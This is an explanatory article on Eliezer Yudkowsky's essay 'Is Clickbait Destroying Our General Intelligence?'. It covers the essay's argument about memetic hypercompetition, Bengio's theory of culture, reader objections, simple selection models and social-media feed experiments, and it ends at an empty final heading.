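# Yudkowsky's "Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?"

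## What does the essay claim, and where did the idea come from?

"Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how modern media may be affecting people's ability to think. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who has argued for two decades that machines smarter than people could cause human extinction. In 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson founded LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better (Gasarch 2022, *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*).

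The essay appeared on LessWrong on 16 November 2018, according to riceissa's *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. Yudkowsky had originally written it for Facebook, probably in July 2017. *Idea Selection and Survival of the Fittest*, a blog post that discusses the Facebook version, dates it to July, and one LessWrong reader remarked that the original had appeared more than a year earlier. LessWrong's users later voted the essay into a printed collection of 44 posts, chosen from the more than 2,000 published on the forum in 2018.

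The essay uses "meme" in the sense the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the word in 1976, for an idea, habit or phrase that spreads by copying from person to person. Selection pressure is how strongly an environment favours some memes over others, which today depends mostly on whether people click, share or watch. Yudkowsky uses "hypercompetition" for competition so intense that only what is optimised for winning survives. Cultural software means thinking habits that people learn from one another rather than inherit genetically, such as answering an argument instead of mocking it.

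Yudkowsky hypothesizes that radio, television and above all the Internet have pushed memes into hypercompetition, and that this is damaging cultural software. He finds the idea plausible but presents no measurements.

### From cultural software to damaged software

Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college, and people had asked him whether others who want to have new ideas should skip them too. He thought this was the wrong question but did not know the right one. Then an acquaintance told him that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had suggested that culture developed much of the software of human general intelligence. If so, how well someone thinks depends partly on which people and books they learned from, and school is only one of those influences.

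Yudkowsky doubts that the cultural part is large, but he thinks it can still matter a great deal. A machine that loses a few simple gears, amounting to 2% of its mass, may lose far more than 2% of its performance. His real-world example is feral children, who grow up without human company and, by most accounts, never fully catch up in language or reasoning. He thinks these children have ordinary human brains but lack the cultural software.

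Yudkowsky worries about a whole society losing some of what culture supplies, a subtler loss than that of a feral child, who lacks nearly all of it. He suggests that modern media cause this loss because memes face harsher selection from a much larger pool, and because publishers can tailor material to narrow audiences. The result is filter bubbles, in which people mostly see ideas that already match their tastes. There, a meme designed only to please can outcompete one that gives up even a little appeal for accuracy.

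Yudkowsky names some likely losses. One is deference to experts, which gives a reader "a couple of hedons" less than hearing that their own intuitions were right all along (Gasarch explains that a hedon is a notional unit of pleasure). Another is fairness between camps. When a few newspapers served everybody, editors had some reason to show readers how to judge the other side's ideas fairly, but a site that serves only one camp has very little. Magazines in the 1950s could also sometimes present a complicated issue as complicated, because there was no crowd of blogs ready to deny the complexity and take their readers.

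The essay's title comes from its argument that what people read affects how they think. People pick up habits of thought by watching others, so bad examples should produce bad habits. Suppose someone politely offers a careful argument. Depending on their upbringing, the listener may answer with equal care, or make fun of the speaker and laugh at how upset they get. Yudkowsky then asks what happens when the careful argument comes from the listener's own brain. This is the most important step in the essay because it turns a complaint about manners into a claim about intelligence. If people who have learned to jeer at careful arguments also jeer at their own, they lose the ability to work anything out. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people turn the habit on themselves, and only remarks that such things tend to spill over.

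Yudkowsky's political example is Occupy, the 2011 protest movement that camped near Wall Street and never settled on a list of demands. He suggests that this could reflect mild damage to a culturally transmitted part of the mind that handles goal-directed behaviour, though he is unsure how far he means this as a metaphor. This is weak evidence because many people in Occupy defended the absence of demands as a deliberate choice, arguing that demands would split the movement or concede too much authority to politicians. The strategy may have been poor, but choosing it does not show that they could no longer think in terms of goals.

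The fiction he grew up on provides a better example. Its heroes, dropped into an alien civilisation, were supposed to consider the aliens' ideas with an open mind and then "steal only the good parts". Yudkowsky regards this as close to an axiom about what any sensible process does with new input. Yet he thinks some of the most successful modern memes contradict it, presumably memes about how borrowing from the wrong camp is disloyal. He writes that "intellectually feral children" is not an entirely inappropriate description of the way some bubbles now talk.

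The argument depends on its opening premise that culture contributes substantially to intelligence. If culture contributes little, the Internet could ruin public discussion without harming people's underlying ability to think.

### How much of intelligence could culture carry?

Yudkowsky cites no particular paper of Bengio's, but the suggestion matches the theory in Bengio's *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), which starts from a difficulty in training artificial neural networks. A network learns through small adjustments that each slightly reduce its error, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a configuration that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Bengio and his colleagues had found that networks with many layers, trained from random starting points, all ended up in different configurations, and that beyond a certain depth extra layers made the results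 worse. When the researchers first trained each layer separately, which amounts to a hint about what the middle of the network should do, the networks reached much better solutions that random starts never found.

Bengio applied this to people. He supposed that high-level abstractions need many layers of processing in the brain, so a person learning alone is unlikely to discover them by chance. Other people supply hints. When two people look at the same scene and one names something in it, trying to predict what the first will say pushes the other towards the same concept. A young animal learns in much the same way from an adult's alarm call at the sight of a predator. Concepts can therefore spread without anyone copying the state of some 100 trillion connections between neurons from one head to another.

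Somebody must still have had each idea first, and Bengio used memes to explain how. A whole population searches at once, passes on what it finds with errors, and combines pieces that different people discovered separately. He expected combination to be the main source of speed, because good partial solutions can be joined without anyone having to find the whole solution at once.

Bengio called these claims hypotheses and listed ways to test them. Some of the engineering is out of date, because researchers have for years trained networks far deeper than those of 2012 without the layer-by-layer preparation. The claim about people does not depend on that detail, only on learners doing better with guidance than without it. He pointed to the effect of education on intelligence as possible support for this.

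Yudkowsky accepts that culture contributes but disagrees about how much. He cut his reasons from the essay and posted them in a comment below it. He argues that DNA is copied very accurately, so evolution can build up long programs in which every step depends on many earlier ones. Culture passes mostly by unconscious imitation, which is sloppy, so it can hold only what he calls shallow algorithms. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each step of a procedure has a 99% chance of being copied correctly, a ten-step procedure is copied intact about nine times in ten, and a thousand-step procedure about once in 23,000.

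To show how much shallow software can still do, Yudkowsky recommended *The Symbolic Species* by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and cited Kanzi, an ape raised among humans. Yudkowsky calls Kanzi a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species. Human company made Kanzi much smarter in some ways than other apes. It did not make him human, which Yudkowsky thinks takes neural machinery that imitation cannot pass on. Kanzi is only one gifted animal, so his case is weak evidence for how much culture adds, though it is somewhat better evidence that culture is not enough.

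Bengio's theory makes the fidelity argument less secure. Bengio agrees that the channel between brains is noisy and narrow, but in his account the receiver rebuilds an algorithm rather than copying it, using the message as a hint along with everything they already know about the world. A short, garbled message can therefore lead to a deep concept. Yudkowsky could answer that the depth then belongs to the learning machinery, which is genetic, and that culture only steers it. The disagreement hardly matters for the essay, because on either account a person who never gets the hints never forms the concept.

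The disagreement does matter for recovery. In the same comment, Yudkowsky wrote that shallow cultural software did not seem to him to take long to redevelop, at least compared with what the genes encode. That is reassuring, which is somewhat at odds with his calling the essay scary. If people can rebuild lost habits quickly, the damage should last only as long as the pressure that causes it. On Bengio's theory, a lost abstraction is harder to recover, because individuals rarely find one alone and a population may have taken generations to find it the first time.

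One reader objected that anatomically modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and civilisation only about 5,000 years ago, so refining the cultural software may have taken nearly all of that time. The reader added that even the idea of drawing seems to have taken tens of thousands of years to become established. Another commenter, gjm, replied that the comparison favours Yudkowsky, because evolution took between 4 and 13 million years to get from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to the human brain, which is 13 to 43 times as long. But gjm also cautioned that memes turn over faster than genes, so one would expect culture to move faster even on problems of equal difficulty, and that neither duration directly indicates how long engineers would need.

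A third reader took the 300,000 years before civilisation as a warning that humans do not reach it easily and might wait as long again after a collapse. gjm was about 96% sure that Yudkowsky had meant only the work of building an AI. He agreed that rebuilding could be slow, partly because people have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. The long wait is in any case a poor measure of how hard the thinking habits were to invent. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate also held people back.

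Another commenter tried to estimate the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains. About 250 stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human line seem to affect brain development, and from these the commenter estimated that the instructions for the two brains differ by around 25,000 bits, or roughly three kilobytes. A difference that small would leave much for culture to explain. The commenter doubted the calculation, with reason. Another reader pointed out that one altered stretch can switch many other genes on or off, so the number of changes is a poor measure of their effects.

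Feral children are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's use of them suggests. One commenter passed on the opinion of zoologist friends that in many of the stories, a family may have abandoned a child in the forest, sometimes because the child was already unfit, and someone found the child before it died. In such cases the disability may have come before the isolation. Bengio, who mentions feral children only as possible evidence, imagined raising an ape without guidance and saw that lack of affection could itself do the harm. His experiment would need a keeper who gives warmth but teaches nothing, and preferably an orangutan, since orangutans are solitary. No feral child has had such a keeper, so the same problem applies to them. The premise does not depend on feral children, because ordinary schooling shows that people learn ways of thinking from others. They were meant to show how large the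 effect is, and that remains unknown.

Bengio also drew nearly the opposite lesson about the Internet. He expected it to speed up the spread of good memes, along with free access to education and research. He saw a danger in memes that spread for the wrong reasons, which he compared to cigarettes and sweets, and he hoped that good rating systems would help people spot them. Yudkowsky fears that clicks and shares have become the rating system, and that they reward memes of this kind.

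### A childhood on old science fiction

The second half of the essay is autobiographical. Shortly after the conversation about Bengio, Yudkowsky realized that his parents' science fiction collection had more or less raised him, and that its books were old. He read Isaac Asimov, H. Beam Piper, A. E. van Vogt, and early Robert Heinlein, since his parents did not want him reading Heinlein's later books. Newer science fiction put him off. *Neuromancer*, the 1984 William Gibson novel that defined the cyberpunk genre, felt "damaged" to him because its flash had displaced its substance.

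Yudkowsky thinks the old books gave him a foundation for judging later ideas. He says he reacted to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on cognitive biases like an Asimov character, fitting the discovery into what he already knew, whereas a Gibson character would have wondered how it looked on a T-shirt. He adds that readers who consider him unusually productive should notice when the writers who formed him worked. Some worked before the "Great Stagnation", the economist Tyler Cowen's name for a long slowdown in American growth. The others came one generation later, but read many old books and watched little television.

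This is one person's life, and it was unusual in many other ways, including the missing years of school. A dislike of *Neuromancer* doesn't measure anything either, though several LessWrong readers shared it. One reader who liked the book replied that damage is the whole point of the genre, in which the world has been wrecked and style is the only thing left that no corporation owns. A culture doesn't have to be damaged to produce a novel about damaged people.

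The most telling reply cited Greg Egan, an Australian author of very rigorous science fiction. Egan told the interviewer Karen Burnham that he read *Neuromancer* in 1985 because he was voting for the Hugo Awards, and that he hated it. Among other things, he didn't believe anyone would plug in a brain interface that someone else could use to hurt them. Cyberpunk's "obsession with hipness" irritated him, and he set out to do something more interesting with its stock elements. The opening of *Quarantine* came partly from that impulse. He wrote *Permutation City* because he wanted to take seriously what it would mean for a person to be software, an idea he thought most cyberpunk writers had wasted on tired crime plots.

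So science fiction after *Neuromancer* produced the same criticism that Yudkowsky makes, as well as some admired novels. The reader who raised Egan took this as a sign that the genre was all right, but worried about mainstream culture because *The New York Times* had barely noticed Egan's books after 1998. Yudkowsky could answer that Egan may be one of those later writers who read the right books. But that answer fits almost any counterexample. If every good recent author counts as a carrier of the old culture, it is hard to say what would show that the culture had survived. Another reader guessed that more science fiction in the 1950s style appears now than in the 1950s, in which case it has only lost prominence.

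One commenter objected that the culture behind Yudkowsky's parents' books, which he treats as the normal state from which things declined, was itself new. Shortly after the Second World War, the commenter argued, a single dominant power had for the first time a unified intellectual life built around a central administrative state and mass media. Earlier centuries had no radio or television to damage them, yet they didn't produce books like Asimov's either, though they had the raw materials. If that is right, mid-century America was a peak with its own causes. Its passing would still be a loss, but weaker competition among ideas could not fully explain the peak, because competition had been weak for most of history without the same result.

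### Where "memetic collapse" comes from

Readers usually call the decline that Yudkowsky describes "memetic collapse". The term comes from another of his essays, *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*. He posted that essay on LessWrong on 7 April 2018, after the clickbait essay had appeared on Facebook but seven months before it was reposted on LessWrong, so people who followed him only on LessWrong saw the term before the explanation. When Gasarch came across the term in the printed collection and searched the web for it, he found only the essay he was already reading. gjm pointed him to a Facebook post. Gasarch's paraphrase of that post mentions hedons and a few newspapers serving all the bubbles, and it closely matches the clickbait essay.

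*Local Validity* is about judging a step by whether it follows the rules, whatever conclusion it leads to. In mathematics, a valid step never turns a true statement into a false one. In argument, it means objecting to bad reasoning for a conclusion one shares, such as offering a single hot day as proof of global warming. In law, it means punishing friends and enemies alike. Yudkowsky thinks the legal case is vital, because people give up the advantages of cheating only while they believe that the rules bind the other side too. A prospective juror in the trial of the drug company executive Martin Shkreli alarmed him by saying, "I can be fair to one side but not the other." He takes this as a sign that people are losing the sense of impartial law, and he blames social media, which constantly shows them examples of the other side cheating. He also allows, half-seriously, that the cause might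 be chemicals from plastic food containers, and recalls that people once offered psychological theories for a wave of violence that turned out to be caused by lead poisoning.

To show what has gone missing, Yudkowsky quotes Piper's 1962 novel *Little Fuzzy*. He says the collapse had begun by then but had not got far into science fiction. In the novel, a company will lose its charter to a planet if the planet turns out to have intelligent natives. Judge Pendarvis is going to try the case himself, and one character explains to another that the judge is neither for the company nor against it: "Frederic Pendarvis' religion is the law, and he is its priest." Yudkowsky's point is that nobody in the scene finds such a judge naive or strange, and that Piper could present him as a type one sometimes meets.

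The date surprised Gasarch, who would have put the start of any collapse later than 1962. It fits the essay, which blames radio and television as well as the Internet, but it also means that the decline must have begun decades before clickbait. The scene is also mixed evidence. The man who needs the explanation had always thought Pendarvis reasonable, and now asks whether the judge is trying to cut the company's throat. He expected a sensible judge to take his side. This is the same attitude as the juror's, and it was already familiar enough in 1962 for Piper to write it into the dialogue.

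## Why would harder competition make ideas worse, and how does this relate to Inadequate Equilibria?

Yudkowsky's explanation for the decline starts from the idea that when people select for a trait only loosely related to quality, mild selection tends to improve quality and harsh selection tends to damage it. In science, his first example, a little pressure to publish may lead scientists to do work that interests more people. If universities judge them very harshly on their publication records, they spend all their time worrying about publishing and the science suffers. He also cites a complaint that competition to get into Harvard produces students who have every standard accomplishment and no idea what else they want from life. His example of mild competition in the media is the magazines of the 1950s.

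Readers recognised this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise hard for the measure. One commenter on *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* imagined a university that let the general public grade its doctoral theses. Students would rewrite their theses to suit the public, and the theses would get worse. The commenter objected only to competition on shallow criteria that people can game, not to strong competition in general.

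### When does harsher selection lower quality?

The commenter's distinction matters because a loose link between appeal and quality isn't enough to make harder competition harmful. Suppose every idea has a score for appeal and a score for quality, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Suppose also that the two scores have a correlation of 0.3 and that readers choose by appeal alone. The most appealing of 10 ideas will have an appeal of about 1.54 on average, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46. The most appealing of 1,000 will have an appeal of about 3.24 and an expected quality of about 0.97. Readers with the larger field therefore get better ideas on average, though still much worse than the best of the thousand, which would have a quality of about 3.24.

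Harder competition would make ideas worse only if writers had to trade accuracy for appeal. Suppose each writer has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy and attention tricks, and each unit adds 1 to a piece's appeal if it goes into accuracy, or 2 if it goes into tricks. A piece with *s* units of effort put into accuracy then has an appeal of *s* + 2(10 − *s*), or 20 − *s*. If a piece needs an appeal of 12 to find an audience, its writer can put up to 8 units into accuracy. If stronger rivals raise the required appeal to 19, the writer can put in only 1.

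In the same model, mild selection could help. With the bar at 10, a writer who puts all their effort into accuracy just gets through, while someone who puts in only 4 units of effort can't score above 8 even by using nothing but tricks. Yudkowsky seems to have had something like this in mind, because he writes that sanity falls off the "selective frontier", and on a frontier, getting more of one thing means giving up some of another.

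The result depends on a unit of tricks adding more appeal than a unit of accuracy. If a unit of tricks added only half a point, appeal would be 5 + *s*/2, and a bar of 9 would force writers to spend at least 8 units on accuracy. Weather forecasting is probably like this, because the audience soon finds out who was wrong. Political commentary mostly isn't, because readers seldom suffer for believing something false about the other party.

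The bell-curve calculation fits people choosing among things that nobody made for the contest, such as an editor picking old stories for an anthology. The effort model fits writers who watch their traffic figures, academics who choose projects because they are publishable, and teenagers who choose hobbies to put on an application form. The Internet brought both situations at once by giving readers a far larger pool to choose from, which should help them, and giving writers quick feedback on which tricks work.

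### The filter-bubble alternative

Three days after Yudkowsky reposted the essay, a reply on LessWrong, *Clickbait might not be destroying our general Intelligence*, proposed a different mechanism. It argues that the total pressure on memes should have been similar in the 1950s, when there were roughly as many people and they socialised about as much as they do now, but that who talks to whom has changed. In 1950 a meme had to appeal to something like a quarter of society, because people talked to their neighbours and read one of a few newspapers. Now a meme can specialise in a tiny group scattered around the world, such as model railway enthusiasts, and competition for that group's attention isn't especially fierce.

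The reply illustrates this with three memes, scored on two qualities, A and B: (10, 0), (9, 9) and (0, 10). In a mixed audience, (9, 9) spreads best because it gives everyone nearly all of what they want. Once the audience splits, people who care only about A pick (10, 0) and people who care only about B pick (0, 10). If A stands for sanity and the two groups are the same size, the A group rises from 9 to 10 but average sanity falls from 9 to 5, without competition having to get harder.

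Yudkowsky's essay also includes filter bubbles, so the accounts overlap. But groups that value careful thought should be under pressure along with everyone else if harsher selection is the main cause, and doing better than before if sorting is. The reply cites LessWrong's existence as evidence for sorting, but this evidence is weak because a small forum of enthusiasts could also survive in a culture that was getting worse.

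The reply is less nostalgic about newspapers than Yudkowsky is. On a minor question such as whether cats are better than dogs, a newspaper with readers on both sides will take whatever position annoys neither side much. This brings it closer to the truth only if cat lovers accept valid arguments for dogs and object to bad ones. A commenter gave a better reason to miss newspapers, which is that pundits write partly for other pundits, including those in opposing camps, while ordinary supporters mostly want to impress other supporters. As political conversation moves from editorials to Facebook pages, people see fewer examples of reasonableness and learn less from them.

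Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that splitting the audience had been good for most people. When everyone watched the same few channels, television offered 20-minute sitcom episodes and five-minute interviews, and programmes had to suit viewers whose taste for complexity was well below the median. Now many people choose ten-hour series with complicated plots and two-hour podcasts. The memes in the reply rest on the opposite assumption, that pleasing everybody requires almost no sacrifice. Suppose instead that the best programme for a mixed audience scores only (4, 4), and that a broadcaster with one channel shows it because losing either half would be ruinous. Splitting the audience then raises average sanity from 4 to 5. Length is a poor sign of care, though, since a podcast host can flatter listeners for two hours too.

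### What do clicks reward in practice?

Whether tricks attract more clicks than accuracy can partly be tested. In the 2010s the news site Upworthy routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and kept the one that got the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 of these headline variations, which received 5.7 million clicks in total. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. Since the story stayed the same, this is good evidence that negative wording attracts clicks. But the effect is small, and a negative headline can still be accurate.

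Ranking algorithms now choose much of what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet. They found that the ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading them.

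Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. When researchers built a feed from the tweets people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views. Giving people what they say they want might therefore make public discussion kinder but also strengthen filter bubbles.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter). They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with the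 users' own, averaging −0.15. This mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in a replication the promoted values slightly matched those of Republicans.

Replies may explain this. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts they object to, so an angry correction can lead X to show them more posts like the one they corrected. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test, and their data on how individuals responded to posts come from only 149 people.

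Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. One component of this measure, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

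The effect on attention is more interesting for Yudkowsky's argument. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already been on the frontier, any change towards calmer content should have lost attention. So at least on X, the trade-off between calmer content and attention was looser than the effort model assumes. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the feeds with added news or with posts that challenged political stereotypes. None of the alternatives detectably improved knowledge of the news, the experiment's closest measure of what Yudkowsky worries about. The browser extension worked only on computers, so Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more.

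A feed can also keep affecting people after they stop using it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues gave X users either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more and moved towards conservative positions. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because people had begun following conservative activists while using the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

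People may need help to say what they would rather see. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about their wishes preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Others, who specified their wishes themselves in a structured format, preferred their feed only 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

### Traps in *Inadequate Equilibria*

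Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about how societies get stuck, in November 2017, about four months after the essay probably appeared on Facebook. The essay never mentions the book, but they share a theme. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the book as a meditation on when it is rational to act as if one knows better than a civilisation's leading experts. Yudkowsky approaches this question by examining the experts' incentives.

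Yudkowsky's main example is a formula for babies who can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades American hospitals used a formula whose only fat came from soybean oil, and many babies suffered liver and brain damage. In a trial he cites of babies who already had liver damage, 37% of those given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those given fish oil.

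Yudkowsky sorts the reasons why such problems persist into three groups:

- The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. A scientist who ran a large, conclusive trial of the formula would win little fame, because journals reward discoveries more than confirmations.
- People who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know it. An honest seller of a used car has this problem, because a dishonest seller would give the same assurances.
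- A whole system may sit in a bad Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire on that basis, and universities hire on that basis because the best work appears in those journals.

The passage in Inadequate Equilibria closest to the essay is part of a conversation between a visitor from a better-run world, a cynical economist named Cecie and a student named Simplicio. The visitor asks why nobody is rioting about the babies. Cecie answers that many people are already shouting about something, and that this cause competes badly for attention because it has no single villain, few people understand the chemistry, and sharing it doesn't make anyone look morally superior. Saying that it really matters doesn't help, because everybody says that about their cause. As in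 the essay, competition for attention has become so intense that being important isn't enough to get noticed.

*Moloch’s Toolbox (2/2)*, a later part of the same conversation, extends the problem to politics. Voters hear so many plausible arguments from people cleverer than themselves that they learn to distrust all of them, including sound arguments for reform. Cecie suspects that radio, and later the Internet, made American politics less local and helped two parties sustain themselves through hatred of each other, but admits not having studied the question.

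The essay blames radio and the Internet for damaging people's ability to think. Inadequate Equilibria blames them too, but for changing the incentives, to which fairly capable people respond sensibly. In the book, Simplicio keeps suggesting that voters are fools, and Cecie keeps finding explanations that don't require this. The essay is surprisingly close to Simplicio's view, except that Yudkowsky blames what people have learned rather than their character.

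In both works, a person who behaves better when others don't loses. If a writer needs an appeal of 19 to get readers, one who goes from 1 unit of accuracy to 8 has an appeal of 12 and gets none. But the effort model isn't quite an inadequate equilibrium in the book's sense, which requires a better arrangement that would hold if people could reach it. A pact among writers to keep their appeal at 12 wouldn't hold, because anyone who broke it could take the whole audience.

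A better arrangement would last only if readers changed too. Readers who grew up on careful writing might reward it, giving writers a reason to produce more. Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, but it fits his view that people learn how to think from what they read. If he is right, careful and careless cultures could both sustain themselves, and the essay would after all be describing the kind of trap found in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

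The essay and *Inadequate Equilibria* seem to conflict on whether people should defer to experts. In the essay, Yudkowsky laments that people have stopped doing so. The book's chapter list, given in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, includes an argument against "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people shouldn't trust their own reasoning over expert opinion.

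Yudkowsky could reply that a parent who works out why hospitals are slow to change a formula, and then reads the trials, has grounds for disagreeing with a doctor, while someone who has read only that their intuitions were right all along does not. The distinction is fair but hard to apply to oneself, because the flattered reader also feels well informed. The advice in *Inadequate Equilibria* is safest for people who already have the habits that the essay says are disappearing.

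### Can communities get out?

Martin Sustrik, a programmer who writes about coordination problems, complained that Yudkowsky had explained these traps very well but proposed no way out. In *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* he turned to Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how real communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. Because anyone can use such a resource, each user has a reason to take too much, and overuse destroys it. Ostrom found communities that had avoided overuse for centuries.

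Sustrik was most interested in how people create such arrangements. Many cities and companies pumped water from natural reservoirs under Los Angeles. The law based each user's rights on past use, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they could. In one of these reservoirs, the Raymond Basin, users were taking 38% more than the rain replaced. Pasadena sued the other users. Nobody could predict who would lose most in court, so 30 of the 32 parties agreed within six months to share the cuts.

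The nearby West Basin had almost 500 parties, and the process took 16 years and cost about $3 million. Users of a third reservoir learned from this and did the same for about $450,000. Sustrik concluded that people can budget for a new institution much as they would for a dam. But a similar attempt in San Bernardino County, where nobody had set up local associations to talk the problem over first, collapsed in political fights.

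Readers' attention resembles the shared resources Ostrom studied in some ways. No publisher can keep others from competing for it, and time people spend on one site is time they can't spend on another. But the communities she found managing such resources successfully had clear boundaries, monitored their members and punished cheating, usually lightly at first. Publishers as a whole have no such boundary, because anyone can start a website. A moderated forum or a scientific journal does have one, so it is a more promising place to enforce standards of argument.

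Yudkowsky's essay raises the further difficulty that people who have lost the habit of answering arguments may be unable to negotiate an agreement. Sustrik's most hopeful case is Gal Oya, an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka where farmers distrusted both the officials and one another, and where people told of past murders over water. Organisers, mostly graduates with farming backgrounds, got small groups working on immediate problems such as a broken gate. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were working together to clear channels that nobody had maintained for years. But these farmers had lacked trust, which may be easier to restore than the habit of answering arguments.

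## Is the decline real? What readers objected and what measurements show

At the end of 2019, LessWrong users nominated, reviewed and voted on the forum's best posts of 2018. According to the published results of the *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible users voted. Yudkowsky's essay finished outside the top 15, while *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, which takes memetic collapse for granted, came third.

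Even the people who nominated the essay weren't sure they believed it. One thought it resembled a kind of story that has usually turned out to be wrong, and wanted others to look for evidence. Another had hesitated to nominate it for the same reason, but decided that the claims were "important if true" and that people should check them. A reviewer recommended it as an introduction to some ideas but not as a basis for firm conclusions. The essay still made it into the printed collection. When Gasarch reviewed the book, he complained that the answer to the title's question was "so obviously Yes", but he gave no evidence.

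Another reviewer split the essay into claims that could be true or false separately: heavily selected memes tend to be worse, these memes damage people's intelligence, people have become worse at settling conflicts across filter bubbles, and the ideas in 1950s science fiction were valuable and are now rarer. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others. Falling reading scores, for example, wouldn't show that people treat their opponents less fairly.

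### Objections from readers

Yudkowsky thought anyone who had watched online discussion from 2002 to 2017 could see it getting worse. A commenter on *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* suggested that people hadn't changed, but more of them were now speaking. Before the Internet, someone with a foolish opinion could reach strangers only by writing something an editor would print. The commenter had never seen an online comment that their relatives couldn't have written years earlier.

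Suppose a forum has 10 careful writers whose work rates 8 out of 10. Then it gains 90 careless writers whose work rates 2. The average falls to 2.6, although nobody has got worse. If the newcomers also post three times as often, less than 4% of posts are careful. Another commenter made a similar point, that on social media prolific, sloppy writers are more visible than slow, careful ones.

This explains what Yudkowsky saw at least as well as his own theory does. It isn't entirely reassuring, though. If people learn to argue from the examples around them, as he thinks, a teenager who joined the forum after the 90 would learn mostly from those 90. One reader didn't share Yudkowsky's impression, having seen fewer uninformed arguments than before, and thought that only political discussion had got worse.

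Complaints about new media are also old. A reader pointed out that Socrates had expected writing to ruin people's memories, and asked whether Yudkowsky was turning into a stereotypical old man. Someone answered that Socrates had been right. A better reply was that people's ability to solve problems must be rising, falling or staying the same, and that a true claim can happen to resemble an old mistake. The next comment suggested that the mistake comes from older people noticing that the young are wrong about things and blaming the medium the young grew up with. This is a good reason to distrust memories of how discussion used to be, but it doesn't count against test scores.

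The reviewer who split up the essay guessed that the total amount of thoughtful writing is still growing, even if its share is shrinking. Similarly, there is probably more classical music now than in 1400, although pop music has overtaken it. If a country went from producing 1,000 careful essays among 10,000 pieces of writing a year to 5,000 among 500,000, a reader who knew where to look would have five times as many to choose from, but one who read whatever turned up would find them a tenth as often. Most children are like the second reader because they don't yet know what to look for. Yudkowsky, for example, read what happened to be on his parents' shelves.

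Another commenter argued that people become harder to fool. Early radio audiences believed almost any authoritative voice, and the first Internet advertisements got very high response rates, but both effects wore off. The commenter expected future generations to find today's influence campaigns charmingly simple. Someone similarly compared the Internet to fast food and cigarettes, which people consume too much of before they learn better. Someone pointed out in reply that American obesity hasn't fallen much, and that smoking fell only after a huge public health campaign by a society that could still reason about the problem. People can also resist manipulation without judging well, by distrusting everything, like the voters in *Inadequate Equilibria* who ignore even sound arguments for reform.

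Several readers asked how anyone could test the essay. One wanted a prediction precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website, to settle. Another doubted that people in the past had borrowed good ideas as readily as Yudkowsky's fictional heroes, given how long Europeans took to replace Roman numerals with Arabic ones. The essay gives no measure of the decline and no estimate of its size, so almost any result could fit it. But researchers could test parts of it by taking letters that newspapers printed in 1950, 1980 and 2010, hiding the dates, and counting how often the writers answered an opponent's actual argument. Using only printed letters would reduce the problem of the 90 newcomers, because editors chose which letters to print in every period.

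### An argument about standards of evidence

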